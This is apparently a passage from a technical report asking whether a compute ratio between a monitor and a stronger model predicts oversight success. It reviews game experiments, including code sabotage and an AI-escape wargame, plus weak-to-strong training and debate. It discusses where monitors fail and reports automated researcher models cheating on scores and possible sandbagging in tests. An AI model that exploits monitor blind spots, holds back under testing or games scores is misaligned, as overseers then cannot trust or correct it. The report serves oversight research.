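An interval set in effective compute also adjusts to the pace of progress, unlike one set in calendar time. At 30x a year, effective compute grows by 2.3x to 5.5x in the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports. If the pace doubled on a log scale, to 900x a year, it would grow by 5.5x to 30x over the same interval. Reports on a fixed schedule would then cover much larger steps in capability, when the company had the most reason to look closely. The requirement to discuss significantly more capable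 models between reports helps, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

The rule's main weakness is that it can miss gains from post-training. An enhancement worth 5x exceeds the 4x interval alone, and one worth 20x spans more than two intervals. Reasoning training was worth about 10x on the tests that Ho and Berg used, and a rule for pretrained models would have missed most of that gain. The six-month condition would eventually have led to new tests, but the wait is the same whether or not there has been a major advance. The officer could order earlier tests, but the company would have had to rely on someone noticing the advance.

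An average over many tests can also hide a change in the one ability that matters. A model might be only 2x ahead on a mix of coding and science questions but much better at planning a biological experiment. And a multiplier cannot restore information that the scores no longer contain, as with the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models mostly passed.

Some of the most informative tests are too slow for any of these intervals. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to resolve its doubts about biological risk, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If effective compute grows 30x a year, the newest model would be about 5.5x ahead of the tested one at the end of a six-month study. A trigger can start the next study sooner but can't shorten it, so the company would have to hold back the newer model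 or apply stronger safeguards while it waits.

A 4x rule is still useful as a minimum if the company measures the complete system, including its fine-tuning, tools and scaffold, on tests of the relevant danger. The company should also run full tests when it adopts a major new post-training method, without first estimating how much compute the method is worth. The interval between tests should shrink as models approach a threshold. Version 2.2 partly allowed for this by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the default 4x when a model was just below a threshold.

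## What a multiplier implies about a monitor's chance of success

A developer planning a new model would like a simple rule, such as "a trusted monitor can oversee a model with up to K times its effective compute".

### What the rule assumes

The rule turns a comparison of general ability into a prediction about a particular contest. That requires five premises:

- One scale fits both systems. The same number predicts how well the monitor catches misbehavior and how well the monitored model hides it.
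- Skill at catching and skill at evading rise equally along this scale.
- The relation holds at the scale in question, and not only for the smaller models used to measure it.
- The tests showed both systems at their best.
- The resulting success rate is high enough for the stakes.

Theoretical work often assumes the first premise. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that the accuracy of a judge and of the stronger systems it judges is the same increasing function of capability. This is a sensible simplification for a theory, and the paper lists it as an assumption. But an increasing function can be steep in one range and nearly flat in another, so we can't infer from this assumption how a tenfold gap affects the judge's chances. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which models a race between AI capabilities and oversight, likewise cautions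 that using their ratio to measure whether oversight is adequate is a modelling assumption.

Xu (2026) proves in *The Oversight Gap* that the information in a transcript also limits the accuracy of any monitor that reads only that transcript, however capable the monitor is.

### Separate ratings for catching and evading

The earlier finding that oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time across a 400-point gap comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They model oversight as a game between a monitor, which they call the Guard, and a monitored model, which they call Houdini. Every language model in the study plays both roles against the others and gets a separate Elo rating for each. If the monitor's rating is E_G and the monitored model's is E_H, the monitor's chance of winning is

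p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the monitor wins half the time. A 200-point lead gives it a 76% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%. The odds, p/(1 − p), are often easier to work with because each additional 400 points of lead multiplies them by exactly ten.

A chess player needs only one rating because both sides play nearly the same game. In oversight, the two sides do different jobs, and separate ratings allow for a model that is a careful reviewer but a poor liar.

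To predict a role rating, Engels and colleagues assume that it depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

- E(g) = E₁ when g is below g₁,
- E(g) = E₁ + m(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂,
- E(g) = E₂ when g is above g₂.

Below g₁, a model can't do the task at all. Above g₂, it does the task as well as anyone can, as good players do at tic-tac-toe. Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises linearly with general ability, and the slope m is the number of role points gained for each point of general ability. The study measures general ability, g, by each model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer.

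Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs competed. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose for better ones and were flat again for the best, as expected from the three-stage curve. The player who goes first can always win, so among the best models the first player's rating stayed above the second player's. If a monitor were in the second player's position, making it more capable would not be enough for it to win.

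### Four oversight games

The main experiments used 14 language models from early 2025 or before and four games.

In the party game Mafia, one model takes the monitor's role by playing five villagers, and another plays a single Mafia member whose identity the villagers don't know. The Mafia member eliminates a villager each night, and each day the surviving players discuss their suspicions and vote someone out.

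In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The judge, which acts as the monitor, reads the transcript and decides which answer is right. It can't see the article the question is based on, because a real overseer would also have less information than the systems it oversees.

In the code-review game, one model adds a hidden flaw to a short program, and the other reviews the program and decides whether someone has tampered with it.

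The last game is a wargame about a fictional company that is close to building a very powerful AI system. One model plays the AI, which tries to escape, and another plays its monitor. Each submits five planned actions per simulated month. A third model, the narrator, writes what happens, tells each side only what that side could know, and decides after five months whether the AI has escaped.

| Game | Monitor's skill as general ability rises | Monitored model's skill as general ability rises |
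|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Rises | Stays nearly constant |
| Code review | Almost flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargame | Rises | Stays mostly constant |

The slopes differ between the two roles in all four games, which contradicts the premise that catching and evading improve equally. The difference favors the monitor in three games and the monitored model in the fourth, code review, which is the closest to what AI companies would want a monitor to do.

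All of these slopes should be interpreted cautiously. In code review, stronger models did better because they more often produced an altered program that worked. Their working programs were no more likely than those of weaker models to get past a given reviewer. The steep slope therefore reflects programming competence more than stealth, and it may level off when nearly every attempt works. Most of the flaws were also simple, and a human reviewer would usually have spotted them, so the game provides little evidence about subtle sabotage in a large codebase. Monitors also started with a clear advantage in this game, and even the strongest monitored models won little more than half the time against the weakest reviewers.

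The game also doesn't penalize a reviewer for flagging honest programs, so a reviewer that flagged every program would win every round but be useless in practice.

The wargame's results depend on role-play, in which a narrator decides whether a plan works. Writing a plan to win over an engineer is very different from carrying it out. Engels and colleagues tried to make escape harder by limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but this had little effect on the results. They suggest that stronger models don't win more often because all the models produce the same kinds of plan. If so, the win rate could start to rise once a model produces a new kind.

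The slopes in Debate depend on the question set. The pattern in the table comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and also appeared on two other sets. On a fourth set, BoolQ, the slopes for both roles were mostly flat. The game also relies on the debaters really opposing each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

### Ordinary mistakes show unequal slopes too

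A monitored model can become harder to check without trying to deceive anyone. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If we count each rejection as a win for the checker, its odds of winning fell about tenfold, a loss of roughly 400 Elo points.

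Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. Strong models are more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so the result looks like a good solution.

Better problem-solvers were usually better checkers, but how much better depended on the problem's difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose linearly with the checker's problem-solving ability. On hard problems it barely rose, and in mathematics it levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. A slope measured on medium problems would therefore overstate how much a monitor's accuracy improves with ability on hard ones. Developers most want a monitor's help on hard tasks, because people find them difficult to check.

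### From Elo points to training compute

The best measurements of how fast an Elo rating rises with training compute come from board games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained programs to play Connect Four and Pentago using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. They varied network size and training length, repeated every run six times, and had the resulting programs play each other. The best program's rating at each compute budget rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

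The line has a simple consequence. If a rating rises by 400α points for each tenfold increase in compute, then a program with K times less compute than its opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + K^α),

counting a draw as half a win. Only the ratio K appears in this formula, so it has exactly the form that a rule about monitors would need. The exponent α varies a great deal between games:

| Game | α | Elo points per tenfold increase in compute | Expected score with a tenth of the opponent's compute |
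|---|---|---|---|
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 30% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 22% |
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 520 | 5% |

Neumann and Gros calculated the last exponent from Jones's Hex results. They don't know why it is so much higher, but suggest that the games or the shape of the networks may be the reason. The Oware exponent is uncertain because the largest programs didn't train properly.

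The straight line ended when the programs approached perfect play, similar to the upper plateau in the oversight games. Elo ratings also fail when results are circular, as when A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ratings calculated from games among players with similar strategies may not predict results against a player who does something new. Neumann and Gros checked for this by matching their Connect Four programs against opponents built from a perfect solver, and found almost the same relation between rating and network size. Nobody has a perfect solver for sabotage, so a similar check on monitors would be much harder.

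Connecting these results to monitors requires two steps, from compute to general ability and from general ability to skill in a role. The board-game studies support the first step only by analogy. Engels and colleagues measured the second step, but they used Chatbot Arena ratings, which reflect what people like to read as well as ability. They suspect this explains some outliers in the counting game. A change of style could raise a model's Arena rating without making it better at finding flaws.

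### When K alone determines success

Writing both steps as straight lines lets us work out when the rule would be true. Suppose general ability rises by s points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Let m_G be the monitor's slope and m_H the monitored model's slope. Let h be the monitor's head start, meaning its lead in points when both systems have the same reference amount of effective compute, C₀.

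The monitor has effective compute C, and the monitored model has K times as much. Only differences between ratings matter, so we can set the zero point wherever we like and write

E_G = h + m_G·s·log₁₀(C/C₀),

E_H = m_H·s·log₁₀(KC/C₀).

Since log₁₀(KC/C₀) is log₁₀ K + log₁₀(C/C₀), subtracting gives the monitor's lead:

E_G − E_H = h − m_H·s·log₁₀ K − (m_H − m_G)·s·log₁₀(C/C₀).

The last term contains the monitor's own compute, and it is zero at every scale only if m_G = m_H, which means that catching and evading improve at equal rates. The chance of success depends on K alone only in that case. Otherwise, a claim that a monitor can handle a K-fold gap is incomplete unless it also gives the monitor's compute.

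K is the wrong quantity to use when either side's slope is zero, and two of the oversight games come close to this. In Debate, the debaters' slope is near zero. With m_H = 0, the lead becomes h + m_G·s·log₁₀(C/C₀), which depends on the judge's compute but not on how far ahead the debaters are. In code review, the monitor's slope is near zero. With m_G = 0, the lead becomes h − m_H·s·log₁₀(KC/C₀), where KC is the effective compute of the monitored model. A bigger monitor of the same type would reduce K but would not increase the lead.

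How much a larger gap reduces the monitor's lead also depends on which system changes. If the other system stays the same, K grows tenfold whether the monitored model gets ten times more effective compute or the developer replaces the monitor with one that has a tenth of its effective compute. The monitor's lead shrinks by m_H·s points in the first case and by m_G·s points in the second.

### A worked example

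Suppose s is 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in effective compute, close to the Connect Four value. The monitor has a slope of 0.5 and a head start of 400 points, and the monitored model has a slope of 1. These slopes are invented, but the monitor's is the lower of the two, as in the code-review game.

When the monitor is at C₀ and the gap is tenfold, the monitor's rating is 400 and the monitored model's is 200. With this 200-point lead, the monitor wins 76% of the time.

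If the effective compute of both systems then grows by a factor of 1,000, the gap is still tenfold. The monitor's general ability rises by 600 points, which adds 300 to its rating and brings it to 700. The monitored model is now four tenfold steps above C₀, so its rating is 800. The monitor is 100 points behind and wins only 36% of the time.

| Monitor's effective compute | No gap | 10x gap | 100x gap |
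|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 91% | 76% | 50% |
| 10 C₀ | 85% | 64% | 36% |
| 100 C₀ | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| 1,000 C₀ | 64% | 36% | 15% |

At 1,000 C₀, the monitor does worse against a model with equal effective compute than it did at C₀ against a model with ten times its own. To get back to a 76% success rate, it would need about three times the effective compute of the model it monitors. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a thousandfold increase takes about two years. In this example, the success rate would halve in that time even if the developer kept every new monitor within a factor of ten of its best model.

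If both slopes were 1, the success rate with a 10x gap would be 76% in every row. If we swapped the original slopes, giving the monitor 1 and the monitored model 0.5, the success rate would rise from 85% at C₀ to 97% at 1,000 C₀. A multiplier of 10 is therefore compatible with success rates from 36% to 97% at 1,000 C₀, and only measuring the slopes can narrow this range. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* uses a different model and similarly recommends measuring the returns to oversight research and how quickly such research gets harder, as well as how much money goes into it.

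Even with equal slopes, the monitor's success rate could still change with scale if one system reached a plateau. Suppose both slopes are 1 but the monitor is already as good as it can get at C₀. With a 10x gap, its success rate would fall from 76% to 50% after one tenfold increase in scale and to 24% after another. Data from models below the plateau could not be used to predict this fall.

The monitor's chance of success also depends on how many Elo points a tenfold increase in compute adds. With equal slopes of 1 and the same head start, a monitor facing a 10x gap succeeds 81% of the time at Oware's 148 points per tenfold increase and 33% of the time at Hex's 520.

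Finally, the calculation is valid only if the ratings reflect each system's best performance. If the monitored model's true rating is 100 points higher than measured, because it held back during testing or testers used a poor prompt, the 76% falls to 64%. The monitor's rating holds only for the inference budget it had in the tests. Refusals can also distort the results. Engels and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of the wargame because it kept declining to play, but its refusals don't show how well it could have played.

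### Overseeing a strong model in several steps

If a gap is too large for one monitor, a developer could try to bridge it with intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They divide the gap in general ability into n equal steps and multiply together the monitor's chances of success at every step, because a failure at one step undermines every later step. Adding a step makes each contest easier but also adds another chance to fail.

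For equal slopes of 1, a gap of Δ general points and a head start of h, the overall chance is

(1 + 10^((Δ/n − h)/400))^(−n).

When the gap and the monitor's head start are both 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%, so two steps are best. Without a head start, two steps are worse than one (6% compared with 9%). In the worked example with unequal slopes, a 100-fold gap in effective compute is also 400 points, and one step again succeeds 50% of the time. With two tenfold steps, the first succeeds 76% of the time and the second 64%, because the second takes place at a larger scale, where monitoring is harder. Both succeed 49% of the time.

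Applying this method to their four games, Engels and colleagues estimated the overall success rate across a gap of 400 points of general ability:

| Game | Nested oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Code review | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Monitors have the lowest success rate in the wargame, even though its slopes favor them. They gain ground as models improve, but they start too far behind for their steeper slope to make up the difference, and the AI escaped in a large share of the games. In code review, monitors start in a good position but have poor slopes. Judging a type of oversight therefore requires both the slopes and the starting position.

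These percentages are extrapolations. The models in the study had Chatbot Arena scores from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so no monitor faced a model 400 points ahead. At 200 points per tenfold increase, the whole range would correspond to a factor of about 23 in effective compute. Engels and colleagues point out that unequal steps might do better than the equal ones they used, so their results are lower bounds if the rest of the model is right.

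The model also makes a large assumption, that winning a contest at one step makes the overseen system fit to oversee the next. But catching a flaw in a program doesn't make the program's author trustworthy. Someone would still have to retrain or replace the author, which the game doesn't represent.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent, which is unlikely if all the models come from one family. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) examines a related arrangement, in which an answer must pass several checks in a row. A checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss those that a particular model tends to make. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot then helps much less than adding checkers whose mistakes are independent. In nested oversight, shared blind spots would concentrate the failures on certain kinds of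 sabotage. The average success rate over many kinds might be no lower than the product, but the rate against the worst kind could be close to zero.

### How much success is enough

A developer can't decide whether to go ahead from a monitor's success rate alone, even if the rate is correct. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight an activity needs and how much it gets. A multiplier at best helps estimate what a monitor can achieve. The amount of oversight needed depends on what the monitored model can access and how much damage one missed action could do.

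Engels and colleagues cite two American safety standards. Civilian aircraft must have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour, and nuclear reactors must keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. These standards can't be compared directly with a win rate, because they count accidents over time, while a win rate describes what happens once a model has tried to misbehave. So a 24% chance of missing an attempt may be tolerable if attempts are extremely rare.

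The risk also depends on how many missed attempts it takes to cause serious harm. Suppose a monitor catches each attempt independently with 76% probability, and the developer shuts the model down after the first catch. The model then has a 24% chance of causing serious harm if one missed attempt is enough, but less than a one-in-a-million chance if it takes ten.

High success rates leave room for only small gaps. In the worked example, with the monitor at C₀, they would require the following:

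| Required success rate | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | Monitored model 100x ahead |
| 76% | Monitored model 10x ahead |
| 90% | Monitored model 1.2x ahead |
| 99% | Monitor about 100x ahead |
| 99.9% | Monitor about 10,000x ahead |

Raising the monitor's chance of success from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, requires roughly 100 times more effective compute. A developer who trusts only its weaker models can't use a monitor that needs 100 times the effective compute of the model it monitors. In this example, a developer who needs 99% would have to increase the monitor's other advantages, for instance by giving it better tools or limiting what the monitored model can do, because changing the compute gap would not be enough.

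The last rows are the least certain. The Elo formula gives a failure rate for any lead, but few experiments are large enough to check the lowest rates. For example, a player 1,200 points behind should win about one game in 1,000. When Neumann and Gros matched their programs against a nearly unbeatable opponent, several of the programs never won, so the calculation gave them a rating of minus infinity. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one attempt in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 independent test attempts without a miss, and those attempts would have to resemble the ones a real model would make.

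### The best case for a local rule

The objections so far apply to a general rule. A developer could more easily defend a much narrower claim about one monitor, one task and the next model it plans to train.

Errors in the slopes matter little when extrapolating over a short distance. In the worked example, suppose the monitored model's true slope is 1.25 instead of 1. With the monitor at C₀ and a 10x gap, the predicted success rate is 76% and the true rate is 70%. With the monitor at 1,000 C₀ and the same gap, the predicted rate is 36% and the true rate is 15%. A straight line fitted to recent models can therefore be useful for predicting the next one even if the true relation is curved.

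A local claim also needs less of the theory. The developer can skip Chatbot Arena and board games altogether and measure the monitor's success directly:

1. Choose the task, for example reviewing changes to a certain kind of code, and fix the monitor's prompts, tools and inference budget as in real use.
2. Test the monitor against several models whose effective compute is known on one baseline curve for that task. Instruct them to misbehave and put real effort into making them good at it.
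3. Record how often the monitor catches them and how often it flags honest work.
4. Plot the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of K. For a fixed monitor, the formula above predicts a straight line.
5. Repeat the tests with an older monitor and older models at the same values of K. If the success rates agree, the two slopes are about equal over that range and K may be enough. If they don't, the developer has measured how quickly the rule goes out of date.

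These tests should use the monitored models' own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* concludes that a checker's rate of missed errors has to be measured on errors made by the model it will check, not on artificial errors or another model's. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the best available substitute is work from its closest predecessors.

K lets the developer forecast the monitor's chance of success before training the new model, which leaves time to build a better monitor. The developer should still test the monitor on the new model once training is finished, and can then compare the results with the forecast. If the new model is much easier to catch than the trend predicted, that is a reason to suspect it of holding back.

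A claim of this kind could read: "On single-file code changes, with 100,000 tokens per decision, monitor B caught 76% of deliberate flaws by models 10 times ahead of it on the baseline for this task, and flagged 1% of honest changes. We tested gaps from 2x to 15x. The rate was the same, within the margin of error, for the previous generation of monitor and models." The numbers are invented, but a developer could measure each of them. The claim would cover a new model 12 times ahead of the same monitor. It wouldn't cover a model 50 times ahead, a different kind of task, or an untested successor to the monitor.

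## What experiments with weak supervisors show

If a weak supervisor could oversee models across the same effective-compute gap on every task, a developer could measure that gap once and apply the result to all tasks. Researchers have tested weak supervisors by having a weaker model either train a stronger one or judge its arguments.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

When people can no longer check an AI system's work reliably, the labels they provide for its training will contain mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by having a small language model provide the labels instead of people. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The models shared a general architecture and a training dataset, so the ratio of two models' compute should be close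 to the effective-compute multiplier between them.

Each experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor, and it then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

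PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already knows how to do many of these tasks from pretraining, so the labels mainly need to show it which task to do. But the PGR varied a great deal between tasks:

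| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% across small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling (predicting which chatbot answer people prefer) | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | PGR changes little |

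Widening the gap therefore had opposite effects on language tasks and chess.

If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, PGR can be converted into a compute multiplier. A student with K times its supervisor's training compute performs like a model trained on correct labels with K^PGR times the supervisor's compute, so it loses a factor of K^(1 − PGR). With a 10,000-fold compute gap, the student performs as if it had 100 times the supervisor's compute at a PGR of 0.5, but only about 2.5 times at a PGR of 0.1.

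A developer who can accept losing a factor of 10 could then bridge a gap of at most

K = 10^(1/(1 − PGR)).

| PGR | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13x |
| 0.25 | 22x |
| 0.5 | 100x |
| 0.8 | 100,000x |

These limits assume that the PGR is the same at every gap, which is clearly false for chess, but they show roughly how much the limit depends on the task. A supervisor that could bridge a 100-fold gap on typical language tasks might bridge only a 13-fold gap in reward modeling, which is closer to what a developer would use to train a chatbot.

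### The same gap with different methods and data

The PGR also depends on how the student learns from the labels. Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

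They also tried crossing the gap in stages, as in nested oversight, with two intermediate models that each labeled data for the next. This helped considerably in chess, where a single large step had worked badly. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling, where the PGR did not fall as the gap widened.

Students fall short of the ceiling partly because they learn the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited labels, a student could learn to copy its supervisor perfectly, and the PGR would be zero. In reward modeling, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the labels once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR in reward modeling and 15 on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

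Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which seems encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people will think, which could make human mistakes easier for them to copy than a smaller model's mistakes are for today's models. The tasks in the experiments may also have been unusually easy to learn from poor labels, because the pretraining text probably included similar questions with good human answers.

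EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the basic experiment with openly available models. Llama 3 8B learned from Qwen1.5 0.5B and beat it on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. The student had 16 times as many parameters, which would mean about 256 times the training compute if training text grew in proportion to model size. The confidence loss helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, too few to rule out chance, and none of the other changes helped consistently. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

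A later experiment had a very different result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two researchers spent a week improving four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat data. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings, then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. The supervisor and student were the same in both cases, so the compute gap between them was also the same.

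Putting 0.97 into the formula above would give a largest gap of about 10³³, which is meaningless because a PGR measured at one gap can't support a claim about much wider ones. The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to other settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and the second-best worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It cautions that this was an early trial of a single idea, but also that the automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they work with.

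They also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries. In a follow-up study of ten kinds of alignment failure, Anthropic (2026) excluded 2.4% of 1,601 automated research runs for cheating. Some of these runs had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

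A student can also do well on the kind of data it learned from and badly elsewhere. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data changed, students trained in the ordinary way often did worse than their supervisors. To address this, they use several supervisors and learn during training how much weight to give each.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in reward modeling. One student beat its supervisor by 1.5 points on the dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.5 points on another dataset about harmlessness. They improved the results by penalizing training that moved the student's internal representations too far from those of the original model. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, though one student still scored 2.6 points below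 its supervisor on a new dataset.

The PGR values that Le and colleagues report include 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%. PGR becomes this extreme when the supervisor and the ceiling score almost the same, because the formula divides by the difference between their scores. If they are 0.1 points apart, a one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 1,000 percentage points. A report should therefore give the supervisor, student and ceiling scores along with the PGR.

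The ratio between two models' sizes alone doesn't determine how much the student gains, either. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used another training method to align models with human preferences. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion, as expected if gaps make supervision harder. But a 7-billion student with a 3-billion supervisor also improved much more than a 3-billion student with a 1.5-billion supervisor, although the two size ratios are similar. The larger pair had both a better supervisor and a better student, so these results can't separate the two effects.

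The supervisor's quality also matters in theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on two things a compute ratio doesn't measure: the supervisor's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy), and whether the student is trained too closely on the supervisor's labels.

Most of this evidence comes from short tasks, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extends it to interactive tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. Strong models that learned from a weak model's recorded attempts consistently outperformed it. On some tasks, combining the best parts of many attempts worked better than training the strong model on expert demonstrations. These results are useful for training agents to take good actions, but a monitor has to recognize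 bad ones.

### Weak judges and debate

In a second kind of experiment, which is closer to a monitor's job, a weak model judges a stronger model's arguments. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers.

Much of the early evidence for debate came from a reading test called QuALITY, in which the debaters can see an article that the judge can't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and that more persuasive debaters further improved their accuracy. But hiding the article creates an artificial gap, because a monitor may see all the relevant code and still be unable to follow it.

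*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in which everyone has the same information. The nine tasks included mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions for each task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. Four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, served as judges on the text tasks.

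Debate beat consultancy overall on every type of task. This is a low bar, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether debate beats a judge that simply answers the question alone. On text questions with no hidden article, that depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
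| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Debate failed at the widest gap and where there was no gap. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to make much use of the arguments, and that debaters no better than Gemini 1.5 Pro could not help it. The one favorable result is only modest evidence because they compared several judges and types of task, so one comparison could have come out favorable by chance. The table also cannot be read as a curve against K, because the judges come from different developers and have no common baseline curve.

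When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B. But all four did best when they could read the article themselves. This suggests that a monitor benefits more from direct access to the evidence than from hearing other models argue about it.

Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate on the reading tasks and made little difference on the other tasks. This is consistent with the nearly flat slope for debaters that Engels and colleagues found in their Debate game. Adding rounds had no significant effect, and asking judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to make them less accurate, possibly because they paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

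Alternatives to debate suit some judges better than others. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* had two strong models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The result comes from only one of the two pairs of strong models; with the other pair, judges of different strength hardly differed. Still, a gap measured with one form of oversight may not apply to another.

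AI judges may also be poor substitutes for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models do so. However, the gap between judges and debaters was narrow for the commercial models. The AI judges were told to hold an assigned view but revise it if the arguments were good enough, and some may have struggled to follow both instructions. Results with AI judges may therefore understate what debate could do for people.

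Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose which answer to defend, as it would in ordinary use. On the text questions with no hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would be 84% accurate without catching any errors. Judges came close to this under consultancy, where they were accurate when the consultant was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Debate made them considerably better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones.

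### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

A monitor's average accuracy can hide the same weakness if it shares the monitored model's blind spots.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap. They start from an older measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 82%. If c_obs is 95%, k is 13/18, or 0.72. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they give the same wrong answer.

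Suppose a monitor answers yes-or-no questions itself and flags the monitored model whenever their answers differ. The share of the monitored model's errors that it catches follows from k and the two accuracies:

| k | Both models 90% accurate | Monitor 70% accurate, monitored model 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 2% |

When k is 0.4, a monitor with the same score as the model it monitors catches fewer errors than a weaker but independent monitor. However, the weaker monitor wrongly flags 30% of correct answers, compared with 6% for the stronger one. An effective-compute multiplier doesn't measure k, so two monitors with the same multiplier can catch very different numbers of errors.

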